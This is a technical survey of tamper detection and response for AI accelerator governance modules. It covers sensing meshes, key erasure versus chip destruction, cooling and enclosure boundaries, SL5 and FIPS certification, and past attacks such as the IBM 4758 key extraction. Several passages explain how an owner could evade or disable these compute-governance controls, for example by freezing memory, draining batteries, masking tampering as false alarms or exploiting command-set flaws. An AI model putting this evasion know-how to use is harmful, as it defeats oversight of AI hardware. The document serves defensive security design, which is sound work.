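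The 2021 design assumed that attackers could not predict how their tools would affect the signal. This assumption is weak when the attacker owns the machine and can rehearse on a copy. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and adds a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two states. Changing the pattern of states changes the fingerprint, so an attacker who does not know the current pattern cannot prepare a false signal to match it.

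Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also wanted to use less of the radio spectrum, since regulators may object to a device that transmits across 7 gigahertz. At full bandwidth, their system detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 positions in a desktop computer. With a fixed pattern and only 20 megahertz, it missed the needle at 77.2% of them. Random patterns gave miss rates between 36% and 70% at the same frequency. The researchers improved on random patterns by tuning the panel to weaken the signal between the antennas, which requires no knowledge of the attack. They conclude that 20 megahertz can be enough, but the range of miss rates shows that detection depends heavily on the tuning.

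Götte and Scheuermann, in *Can't Touch This*, proposed an inertial security module, in which the mesh rotates. Staat and colleagues give its speed as more than 500 revolutions per minute. At that rate, a point on the mesh 10 cm from the axis travels at over 5 metres per second and passes a stationary probe about eight times a second. An attacker cannot simply work through a gap, so the mesh can be coarse. They would have to move their tools with the mesh or stop it, and a motion sensor can detect a change in speed. The drawbacks are that a motor has to run for as long as the module needs protection, and that wear in a bearing could look like an attack.

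### Light, voltage, temperature and radiation

Some attacks disturb the module's boundary only when it is too late to erase the keys. Below about −20 °C, a common type of memory retains its contents for several seconds after losing power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for minutes. An attacker could freeze a module, disconnect the power, cut through the mesh and move the memory chips to a test rig before the keys fade. Ionising radiation can also fix the contents of memory in place. *Tamper Resistance* reports that the better modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms.

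Light sensors detect an opened case, and voltage sensors detect attempts to inject faults through the power supply. Petrie and Aarne also suggest monitoring for lasers and the rate of temperature change. They propose a network of sensors, each able to trigger the response by itself, so that an attacker cannot disable them all at a single point. O'Gara and colleagues propose having the different protections check and trigger one another, which makes it harder for an attacker to study them one at a time.

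Even if a module detects an intrusion promptly and erases its keys, traces of them may remain in memory. In one security module that had held the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values at power-up, enough to recover the keys. A designer therefore has to test whether keys can be recovered after erasure.

### Why erasing a key may not be enough

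Erasing secrets, or zeroisation, is the standard response to tampering in banking modules. Suppose an enclosure protects an accelerator, a model's encrypted weights and the governance module's key for signing reports. When a thief breaks in, the module erases its keys. The thief cannot decrypt the weights or forge a report, so the response has succeeded even though the chip still works.

By contrast, an owner who wants to train a forbidden model has their own code and data and has no use for the weights or the signing key. Erasing these leaves the accelerator's arithmetic units and memory intact, and the owner can then remove or bypass the module that used to limit them. The owner might even trigger the erasure on purpose to disable the module.

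If the module only reports, the missing key at least reveals the owner's tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone should investigate when the signals stop. This deters only attackers who want to stay undetected.

Tamper response can stop an open attacker only if the chip cannot run without the secret. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting the key that a GPU needs to boot, or the calibration constants for its input and output circuits. In a PUF enclosure, the key could decrypt the firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could use it on every device, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

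Calibration constants seem more secure if they differ from chip to chip, because a leak about one chip would not compromise the others. But the manufacturer's procedure for finding the constants could also leak. The protection would then depend mainly on how expensive it is to repeat the procedure on each chip.

### Permanent disablement

The alternative is to destroy the chip's ability to compute. The main options are at different stages of development and suit different kinds of hardware.

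| Method | Effect | Suitable for existing accelerators? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor discharge | A surge of voltage burns out critical circuits | Yes, with simple additional circuits | The capacitor must hold its charge until the attack |
| Antifuses | Thousands or millions of links close permanently and leave the chip in a state in which it cannot run | No, they have to be part of the chip's design | Years of development with the manufacturer |
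| Nanothermite | A thin reactive layer ignites on the chip and destroys its circuits with heat | Possibly, since the layer goes on the surface | Experimental, with a risk of heat damage nearby |
| Erasing reprogrammable logic | The chip loses the layout of some essential circuits | No | One leaked copy of the layout may restore many chips |

Unlike an ordinary fuse, which conducts until it breaks, an antifuse starts as a gap that a high voltage turns into a permanent connection. Petrie and Aarne consider disabling the chip with antifuses highly effective if they are spread throughout the accelerator. Their number and position should make them hard to bypass one by one. A capacitor that discharges through a few wires is easier to add but probably easier to disconnect, so the capacitor and its wires need to be well inside the boundary.

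Nanothermite consists of tiny reactive particles that a small electrical pulse can ignite. According to Anderson, some military equipment has memory chips in steel cans with a thermite charge calculated to destroy the chip without releasing gas from the can. O'Gara and colleagues cite work on other methods, such as releasing acid onto the silicon or shattering it with a material that expands when heated.

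There is much less evidence for these methods than for the sensors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence for practical success in tamper-proofing as limited, and O'Gara and colleagues add that existing techniques have not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips. A test would need to show that the accelerator stays unusable after an expert has tried to repair or rewire it, not only that the chip stopped working.

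### Power when the device is unplugged

Banking modules use batteries to keep their sensors running. The manufacturer has to arm the module at the factory, so the battery must last through shipping and storage as well as use. HP's module uses two batteries on its main board and eight on an expansion card. Once the battery runs out, the keys are gone and nobody can be sure that the enclosure is intact. Staat and colleagues likewise say that a radio system must treat even a temporary loss of power as tampering, because someone could have altered the monitoring circuit while the power was off.

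Key erasure fails safely, at least at normal temperatures, because keys in volatile memory disappear when the battery dies. Physical destruction needs energy, however, so the accelerator stays intact if an attacker can drain the battery and the capacitor without triggering an alarm.

The module can avoid this by acting while it still has some energy. O'Gara and colleagues propose a large battery outside the enclosure and a smaller one inside. If someone removes the outer battery, the inner one triggers the response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. Capacitors could also trigger the response when the last battery is nearly empty. But then a chip forgotten in a warehouse would eventually destroy itself, so the supply chain would need to keep chips powered, much as it keeps frozen food cold.

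A PUF enclosure protects its key without a battery, which makes it attractive for storage and transport. But it does not ensure that tampering permanently disables the chip, because an owner could switch off the power, open the enclosure and disconnect the antifuse circuit. The key would be lost, but the accelerator would still work unless it depended on something that only the key could decrypt. A designer must therefore either make that dependence strong or use a battery and accept the accidents that come with it.

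### False alarms

Every threshold is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms. Anderson lists vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference as causes of false alarms, but considers temperature the worst. The IBM 4765 is specified to operate only between 10 and 35 °C, while an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C. Suppliers therefore send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. Anderson's group bought some on eBay, and they no longer worked when they arrived.

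Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of modules trigger falsely each year and that each false trigger destroys an accelerator. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year, which is small compared with ordinary failures. Llama 3's cluster of 16,000 GPUs had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and false triggers at this rate would have destroyed two or three GPUs in that time. At 1% a year, the larger fleet would lose 1,000 accelerators, and the owner would have a much stronger case against the whole system.

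The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which many false alarms have a common cause, such as a cooling failure that heats a whole hall beyond the permitted range. A fleet can keep running if it loses two accelerators a week, but it may take months to recover from losing 20,000 in an afternoon. A sensible design for permanent disablement would therefore halt the chip in response to heat or cold and destroy it only if the boundary is broken. However, attackers would then look for intrusions that only halt the chip.

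Adding sensors increases the risk of a false alarm if any one of them can trigger the response. Ten sensors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% a year, have a combined rate of about 0.1%. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most false alarms, but an attacker could then prevent the response by disabling all but one sensor.

PUF enclosures have a similar trade-off, because every restart can fail. If 100,000 modules restarted once a week, the error rates simulated by Garb and colleagues would mean 5 to 21 failures a year at 20 °C. Letting the module repeat the measurement before it erases anything would probably prevent many of these failures, since some of the error is random noise.

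To be 95% confident that a real system's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% a year, one would need about 3,000 device-years of testing with no false alarms, such as 3,000 protected accelerators running for a year. The ten-day radio test amounts to about 0.03 device-years, and the researchers used the same measurements to choose a threshold that gave zero false alarms. The test shows that the method can work in a running server, but it gives almost no evidence of how often false alarms would destroy accelerators in a large fleet.

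False alarms can also help a covert attacker. If a fleet normally loses 100 accelerators a year at random, the total will often vary by 10 or more in either direction. An owner who ruined another 10 or 20 while practising an attack could blame faulty sensors, and a regulator could not disprove this from the total alone. The regulator would need to get the dead modules back and examine them for signs of tampering.

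## Fitting a secure enclosure around an AI accelerator

A cryptographic card is fairly easy to seal because it gives off little heat, exchanges short messages with its host computer, and can be thrown away when it breaks. An AI accelerator is much harder to seal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) lists the differences a designer would have to deal with before adapting an existing enclosure. GPUs give off far more heat and can get hot enough to upset the calibration of the tamper sensors. Their connections to other chips may be more extensive or more delicate. GPUs also fail frequently, which is a problem if nobody is supposed to open the enclosure.

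The difficulty of each problem depends on whether the designer encloses a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, a rack or a whole data centre.

### Removing the heat

According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. At that power, the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack would produce 86 kilowatts, all of which has to cross the boundary.

One option is to put a thin protective layer between the chip and its cold plate, the liquid-cooled metal block that presses against it. The temperature difference across the layer is ΔT = qL/k, where q is the heat flow per unit area, L is the layer's thickness and k is its thermal conductivity. Petrie and colleagues (2024) calculated a difference of about 42 °C for an 820 mm² chip giving off 700 watts through 2 cm of copper. If the outside of the copper were at 20 °C, the chip would be at 62 °C, which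 is acceptable.

But plain copper cannot detect tampering. A security mesh needs insulation between its tracks, and common circuit-board plastics conduct heat roughly 2,000 times worse than copper. A continuous plastic film just 10 micrometres thick would resist heat flow as much as the 2 cm of copper, and a film of 100 micrometres would add more than 400 °C. So a designer cannot simply put the meshes that protect banking modules under a cold plate. The designer would need an insulator that conducts heat well, such as certain ceramics, or would have to put the cold plate inside the boundary.

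If the cold plate is inside the enclosure, coolant can flow in and out through pipes. To carry away 1,200 watts while warming by 10 °C, water has to flow at about 1.7 litres a minute. At one metre per second, this requires a pipe 6 mm wide, and an attacker would need a hole only 3 to 6 mm wide to open a chip's package. Petrie and Aarne suggest a liquid-permeable defensive layer in the pipe. Bends would also make it harder to insert a straight tool.

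A closed loop avoids the open pipe by circulating coolant entirely within the enclosure and passing its heat to a second stream of liquid through a heat exchanger at the boundary. An attacker would then have to cut through the exchanger's metal wall, which the sensors can monitor. This looks like the most secure liquid-cooled option, but it also seals the pump and coolant inside the enclosure, so a worn pump bearing or a slow leak could disable working accelerators.

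Air cooling needs much larger openings. Removing the same 1,200 watts with the same 10 °C rise takes about 6,000 litres of air a minute. Petrie and Aarne propose blowing the air through metallised foam, which blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. They note that the radio prototype has so far been tested only against metal probes. Nvidia's newest racks need liquid cooling to pack their chips closely enough, so the foam would mainly suit older, air-cooled servers, though a retrofit programme would probably have to include many of those.

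### Links across the boundary

Any data that crosses the enclosure's boundary on a wire needs encryption, because an attacker can tap the wire outside. The amount of data depends heavily on where the boundary is. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators over NVLink (Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection) and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard connection that leads to the wider network. Far less crosses the edge of a data centre. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device at that edge to record the traffic, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering users' requests would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, even if it wrapped every word fragment in its own bulky message. That is less than a twentieth of the NVLink traffic of a single H100.

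Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. If an H100 did this work itself, protecting all its memory traffic would use about 11% of its computing power, NVLink traffic about 3% and PCIe traffic about 0.5%. A boundary around the chip package encloses the memory, so memory traffic doesn't need this protection. A boundary around the rack also encloses NVLink.

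Delay matters too, since accelerators in a training run constantly wait for one another's results. The usual encryption method, AES-GCM, adds little delay because the hardware can prepare a stream of random-looking bits before the data arrive, combine the two almost instantly, and send the authentication code afterwards. Network switches are more of a problem because in some clusters they add up results from several accelerators in transit, which they cannot do with encrypted data unless they have the keys. Switches that hold keys would need secure enclosures of their own.

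Some of this encryption has reached commercial products. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including all of NVLink. This makes a small boundary more practical than it was in 2024, because the links that leave it no longer have to carry readable data. But encrypted links don't stop someone from opening a chip and editing its circuits, so they cannot replace an enclosure.

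### Where to draw the boundary

The table compares five boundaries. Petrie and Aarne give estimates in years only for integrated hardware and for a first tamper-evident retrofit. The order of the other entries follows from Petrie and Aarne's argument that larger enclosures need less tailoring to a particular accelerator.

| Boundary | Attack surface | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Repair | Time to deploy |
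|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Smallest, but all links to other chips cross it | 1 | Replace the sealed package; everything around it stays accessible | Longest: 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |
| Board | Small, with connectors and cooling to protect | Usually 1 | Replace the sealed board, even if only a cheap part has failed | Retrofit possible, but with a new design for each type of board |
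| Tray | Moderate, with more cables and pipes | Usually 4 to 8 | One fault affects several accelerators | Retrofit; perhaps 1 to 3 years for tamper evidence |
| Rack | Large, with doors, power supplies and main coolant pipes | Up to 72 | Spare accelerators or supervised opening | Similar to a tray, and easier where racks follow a standard |
| Data centre | Largest, and includes staff, doors and ducts | Thousands or more | Close to normal, but under supervision | Basic monitoring soonest; protection against states takes years |

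A large enclosure has less surface per accelerator to monitor than many small ones, but this helps the defender little, because an attacker needs only one weak spot and a larger surface has more room for flaws. Each breach also gives the attacker access to more accelerators. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators could have 16,000 separate enclosures or 223 rack-sized ones. If 100 teams each needed two days per enclosure, they would need 320 days to breach all the single-chip enclosures but less than a week to breach all the rack-sized ones.

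The comparison applies only to the enclosure, because the attacker would still have to defeat the module on each accelerator inside. It still suggests using two boundaries, with a hardened chip inside a protected rack. Petrie and Aarne favour this layering because the outer enclosure makes it harder to get tools, such as a focused ion beam, to the chip. Each layer also adds false alarms, and a false alarm at the rack boundary could destroy 72 accelerators if the response were permanent.

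Some proposals rely mainly on the building's security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers "pods" of closely connected chips, data centres in shipping containers and ordinary data centres. It recommends overlapping sensors, such as infrared cameras, radar and accelerometers, which can detect tampering with a machine without revealing what it computes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system for existing AI hardware. The system depends on access control, guards and inspection to make sure devices are correctly wired, so nobody has to inspect the silicon in depth. A FAR.AI talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending attestation to an entire data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access.

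These approaches avoid the cooling and bandwidth problems almost entirely. Their weakness is that people enter and leave every day, and everyone who works inside can reach all the accelerators. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. That judgement concerns outsiders breaking in, and an owner attacking their own building starts from a better position.

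### Repair and spare capacity

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 gives an idea of how often a large cluster needs attention. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused at most about 360 of the 466 interruptions in 54 days on its 16,000 H100s. If each of those problems had required replacing an accelerator, Meta would have replaced 15% of its accelerators a year. The true replacement rate must be lower, because some faults were in other components and others would have cleared after a restart. The figures also come from one cluster, and Nvidia has since replaced the H100 generation twice.

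Suppose that 5% of accelerators fail each year and need replacing. The chance of at least one failure in the first year is 5% for an enclosure with one accelerator, 34% with eight, and 97% with 72, so a 72-accelerator rack that nobody may open will almost certainly contain at least one failed accelerator within a year.

The first solution is to include spare accelerators. Solid-state drives already do something similar, with extra memory cells that replace worn ones. If spares fail at the same rate as the rest, a rack would need about 24 of them to have a 95% chance of still having 72 working accelerators after four years. At a failure rate of 1% a year, six would be enough. The owner could instead run every accelerator from the start and accept a gradual decline, which would reduce the rack's capacity by an average of about 10% over four years at the higher rate and 2% at the lower.

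Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. A sealed rack is therefore plausible if 1% of accelerators fail each year, but developers would be hard to persuade if 5% do. The effect of a failure also depends on how the accelerators are connected. In an NVL72 they connect through central switches, so the rest can keep working if one fails. Google's TPUs pass data along a grid, where one failed device can disrupt the routes between its neighbours.

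The other answer is supervised repair. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, inspectors would be present a great deal at first and return later on occasions such as when the owner wants to replace failed hardware. With 16,000 accelerators and a 5% annual failure rate, they would attend 800 replacements a year, or more than two a day. Opening each rack only once a year would take 223 visits, and failures accumulating between visits would reduce capacity by about 2.5% on average. Combining a few spares with an annual opening seems much more practical than either permanently sealing the rack or sending an inspector for every fault.

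If the enclosure is small, the owner can unplug a sealed board and fit another without opening either. But if the boundary also includes a pump, a voltage regulator or a network card, the failure of a part worth a few hundred dollars can put an accelerator worth tens of thousands out of service. Designers should therefore leave the parts that fail most often outside the boundary, as long as an attacker cannot use them to bypass the module.

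### Retrofitting or building it in

Integration at manufacture gives the best protection. If the governance module is on the accelerator's own die, nobody can divert the chip from the supply chain before the module goes on. A chip-sized enclosure could also travel with the chip from the beginning. The main obstacle is time. Petrie and Aarne add two periods together:

- Chip companies might need 1 to 4 years to add the changes to all the leading accelerator designs.
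- After a new generation goes on sale, the old one remains useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work in earnest. If work started in October 2026, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034, well after the 2027 deployment deadline Petrie and Aarne wanted. The second period also depends on computing power continuing to grow rapidly. If growth slowed, older chips would make up a significant share of total computing power for longer, and an owner could keep training competitive models without a security module.

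A retrofit can cover chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting known tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce a deployable result in one to three years. A third party could do much of this work without access to a chip company's designs. A rack enclosure built to an open standard such as MGX, which the NVL72 uses, could fit products from more than one manufacturer.

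A retrofitted accelerator has no protection if it disappears between the factory and the workshop where the enclosure is added. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2024 that cryptographically pairing the accelerator with its secure processor would help, because the accelerator would not run without it. But the accelerator must have this feature when it leaves the factory, so for chips already sold the only remedy is to account carefully for each one. Existing chips may also have been in their owners' hands for years before the enclosure is fitted, and a seal cannot show what happened to a chip before it was applied.

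The two approaches can be used in sequence. A rack or tray enclosure could provide tamper evidence within a few years, while chip companies develop modules and antifuses for later generations. However, the temporary enclosure might become permanent, leaving nothing to stop an attacker who tampers openly.

### Prototypes for accelerators

There is little public evidence of a working enclosure for accelerators. In 2024, the flexHEG researchers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, including the AI processor, but they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could measure power use in fine detail. This helps with monitoring workloads but provides little evidence of whether an enclosure would survive an attack.

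The company TamperSec works on this problem. In a post recruiting an electronic engineer for the company, jonathan h describes its product as a physical enclosure for AI hardware that prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to chips. This is a strong claim, and the post gives no test results to support it.

A 2025 talk at the hacker conference BSides Las Vegas presented research on tamper response, which tested ways to make a GPU destroy itself using commercially available products. The abstract suggests packaging valuable chips with a tamper sensor and a self-destruct mechanism during manufacture, and calls the method immediately deployable. That may be true of the destruction, but reliably sensing an intrusion around a hot accelerator is a separate and probably harder problem.

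Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one side builds a verification system and the other tries to break it. The first configuration uses a server control board and a programmable network card to check firmware and monitor data traffic. It has no secure enclosure around the accelerators, but an enclosure would need the same adversarial testing before anyone relied on it.

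### The SL5 draft standard

AI companies may end up paying for some of this technology to protect themselves. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level on RAND's 2024 scale for protecting model weights from theft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out the first draft of detailed requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

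The draft requires protection at several of the boundaries. Accelerators that handle protected models must have tamper protection for their computing cores and memory, wherever data are unencrypted, as well as for the small security processor, and must encrypt their links to one another. Chip companies must apply anti-tamper measures throughout design and manufacture. Buyers must inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. The racks have shielding against radio emissions and stand in a "Red Zone", a hardened area with interlocking doors where at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

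Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose the mechanisms, including the enclosure, based on its own risk assessment. They leave open whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time and whether the most sensitive systems need isolation by rack, room or building. The tamper response may include erasing secrets, which is enough against theft, but their draft does not call for destroying the accelerator.

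The same controls would need different people in charge for a governance module. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer can accredit the facility, and both people in the two-person rule can be company employees. This is reasonable against an outside spy, but it does not constrain the company. A regulator could perhaps require one of the two people to be an inspector.

The draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from Red Zones because they could leak secrets, but the proposals for monitoring whole data centres depend on cameras that outsiders can check. An owner could reasonably refuse those cameras to keep its models secure. The designers of a governance scheme would then have to show that their sensors cannot leak anything valuable, or put the boundary close enough to the accelerator that nobody needs to film the room.

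## When circumvention can be called infeasible

Circumvention is infeasible if no attacker of a stated class, with stated equipment and time, can succeed on even one device. An attack that destroys the accelerator doesn't count as a success unless the attacker only wanted a signing key and extracted it first.

Because the standard applies to "even one device", it is much stricter than requiring that circumvention be expensive. A module that a laboratory can defeat in a month for $1 million may be good enough for many purposes, but defeating it is feasible.

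A description of the attacker's class should include a date, because attackers' access to equipment changes. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM engineers proposed three classes in 1991: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. IBM later designed its 4758 banking module to stop funded organisations. But outsiders can now rent the equipment that once set those organisations apart, such as a focused ion beam for about $100 an hour.

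### The difference from cryptography

Cryptographers also call attacks infeasible, but they can usually estimate how much computation an attack would take. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. A million machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would take about five trillion years on average to find the right one. This calculation assumes there is no shortcut, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use. However, anyone can study a public cipher without buying hardware, and the margin is large enough to absorb a modest shortcut.

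No such calculation exists for a mesh or a light sensor. The evidence that circumventing them is infeasible is that people have tried the known attacks and failed, as Anderson and his students did with the 4758's hardware. If ten equally capable groups had tried independently and all had failed, one could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of such groups would succeed.

Attacks that nobody has thought of are a bigger problem. In 2001 Anderson advised the chip company Actel on the design of the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with defences against all the attacks its designers knew about. By 2009 his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov had found a new attack that worked. Transistors give off a few photons when they switch, and a detector sold to amateur astronomers could pick them up. Raising the supply voltage from 1.5 to 2 volts increased the number of photons sixfold, and briefly raising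 it to 2.5 volts increased it another fourfold. This was enough to read the encryption key as it crossed the chip. The claim that the chip's defences were sufficient had turned out to be false, even though the defences had not weakened since 2001.

### Four premises

The argument that a module is infeasible to circumvent needs four premises:

1. The boundary covers every path by which an attacker could reach or influence the module.
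2. The sensors and the response act before the attacker gets what they want.
3. The logic inside has no flaw that an attacker can exploit through the module's normal connections.
4. No secret that would open the device exists anywhere else.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If a designer were 95% sure of each premise, and the doubts were independent, they could be only about 81% sure of the conclusion.

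IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are the best available test of these premises because their makers and attackers have published so much about them. They are also much easier to seal than an accelerator.

### The boundary, the sensors and FIPS 140

Even on a small card, blocking every path of attack takes a lot of work. Besides the mesh and the temperature and radiation sensors, the IBM 4758 has solid aluminium shielding against radio emissions and a filter on its power supply, so that power fluctuations don't reveal its calculations. The shielding is inside the mesh because an attacker could otherwise cut a slot in the metal and use it as an antenna. In 2001 the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of web pages by Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, reported that no physical attack on the card was known.

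The second premise is harder to check than it looks, because it can depend on parts that nobody designed for security. Anderson warns that a product may pass a test for traces of erased keys with one batch of memory chips and fail it with the same make of chip a year later. The chip manufacturer has no reason to keep the memory's retention of erased data constant.

Buyers mostly rely on certificates for both premises. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 1 covers basic modules, which may be only software. According to Anderson, a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat Level 3. IBM (2021) describes Level 4, the highest, as a standard for detecting and responding to attempts at physical access and to attacks that use conditions such as voltage and temperature. The gap between Levels 3 and 4 is wide because IBM's engineers proposed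 six levels, and the standard adopted only the lowest three and the highest.

A Level 4 certificate is useful evidence that a boundary and its sensors work against known attacks, but it leaves out a lot. Critics of the older versions of the standard, FIPS 140-1 and 140-2, complained that they did not cover buffer overflows (where too much input overwrites a program's memory), flaws in a module's command set, or some side-channel attacks. FIPS 140-3, which came into force in 2019, refers to international standards instead. Under FIPS 140-2, manufacturers could also request an assessment of "other attacks", such as power analysis, for which the standard had no set tests. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for the IBM 4770, marks this category as not applicable.

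A FIPS certificate also doesn't show that a module can stop an attacker who tampers openly from computing, since IBM's cards only have to erase their keys when they detect tampering.

### How the 4758 lost its keys

The 4758's enclosure held, but the third premise failed. In November 2001, Clayton and Bond showed how a dishonest bank employee could get keys out of the card through its ordinary commands. The card was running the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), IBM's software for cash machines, which came free with it. According to the University of Cambridge pages, the employee would need:

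- about 20 minutes alone with the device;
- permission to use one command, which combines parts of a key;
- a $995 circuit board, programmed to search for keys;
- about two days of searching.

The attack yielded every DES and triple-DES key that the software held. Ordinary DES keys are short enough for a cheap machine to find by brute force. A triple-DES key is normally much longer, but if its two halves are identical, it is only as strong as a DES key. The CCA would export a strong key encrypted under one of these weak ones, so an attacker who found the weak key could decrypt the strong one. In February 2002 IBM released a version that blocked such exports and stopped the person who tests a key from also changing it. Arnold (2002) added in *Re*, a reply sent to a security mailing list from an IBM address, that nobody had reported an actual attack of this kind.

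The card was certified at the highest level available, but the certificate did not cover the CCA. For the 1998 validation, IBM (1998) defined the module as the hardware and the small program that starts it, and told developers to have their own software evaluated separately. NIST's later *Certificate #121* also covered part of the operating software, and it lists the card at Level 3 overall but Level 4 for physical security. A buyer who saw only "Level 4" could easily have thought that the keys were safe from any attack.

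Modules from several other makers have had logic flaws. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune fed unexpected inputs to the software emulator in a Gemalto security module's development kit. They found a buffer overflow, confirmed it on a real module, and wrote code that could install their own firmware and download all the module's secrets. An owner with thousands of accelerators would much prefer this kind of attack to drilling, because it works equally well on every unit.

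A governance module may be harder to secure than a bank's security module. According to Anderson, Visa occasionally required new commands for its payment network, and these created new weaknesses in every maker's modules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that calls for no viable bypass, also asks for maximum flexibility in the module's rules, with a processor that can check compliance using general-purpose computation. These two demands conflict, since each new rule adds logic that might contain a flaw.

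Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design so that outsiders can check it, or using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Using three processors would stop a flaw in one from deciding the outcome, but it wouldn't protect against a mistake in the rules that all three apply. It might also give a saboteur more processors to compromise.

### The record of current Level 4 devices

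In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but there was little public information about their defences. Petrie and Aarne thought it was unclear how well the devices would resist an attack by a state.

The newer certificates cover more than the one from 1998:

| IBM card | What the certificate covers | Overall level | Status |
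|---|---|---|---|
| 4758, 1998 | Hardware and start-up software | 4 | Under FIPS 140-1, since replaced |
| 4758, later certificate | The same, plus part of the operating software | 3, with physical security at 4 | Historical |
| 4769 | The card as a security module | 4 | Historical |
| 4770 | Hardware and the firmware that carries out users' commands | 4 | End date 21 September 2026 |

Including the command firmware, as IBM did for the 4770, closes part of the gap that Clayton and Bond exploited. NIST's *Certificate #4079* lists the 4769 as historical because its validation period ended, which does not mean that anyone has broken the device. All certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard become historical on 21 September 2026, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*.

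The lack of a published break is weak evidence about what states can do, because they have good reason to keep a successful attack secret. A hardware security expert told interviewers for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whenever the security community had got hold of a hardware security module, it had broken the security guarantees. This seems to contradict the record of IBM's enclosures, but the remark may include attacks on software, and elsewhere the same work uses "hardware security module" for security regions on a chip. The remark also comes from a single interview, so it doesn't outweigh years of failed physical attacks on the 4758. Together, the two accounts suggest that breaking a module's security guarantees is often easier than physically breaking into its enclosure.

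### Shared secrets and class breaks

A module with a perfect enclosure and perfect logic can still fail because of a secret held somewhere else. Pay-TV companies often put the same key in every subscriber's card, so extracting it from one card was a class break that let pirates make any number of copies. By contrast, a thief who opens a bank card can usually loot only one account.

The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993, also had a key common to all units. The chip attached a field to each message so that the FBI could decrypt the message, and the common key protected a checksum that was supposed to stop users from substituting a false field. Opening one chip could have exposed the key for all of them. Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the checksum without opening a chip. Because it was only 16 bits long, a user could find a false field that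 passed after about 65,000 tries and send messages that the FBI could not read.

Giving each device its own key does not help if someone keeps a list of the keys and an attacker copies it. Edward Snowden reported that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had hacked the system Gemalto used to load keys onto SIM cards and copied millions of the keys. A governance module could avoid this by generating its private key on the chip and exporting only the public half. Anderson notes that this slows manufacturing and seems to require a random number generator on each chip.

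Secrets can also spread while the devices are in use. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for encrypted clusters, each accelerator encrypts its outgoing data with a single key that it shares with all the intended recipients. Someone who breaks into one recipient could read or forge traffic from every accelerator that sends to it. This is a good reason for a strict definition of infeasibility to count even one compromised device.

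### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes a different approach to the problem, which depends less on an enclosure. Petrie would scatter thousands of security blocks across the accelerator and make each one responsible for a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
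2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it out through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

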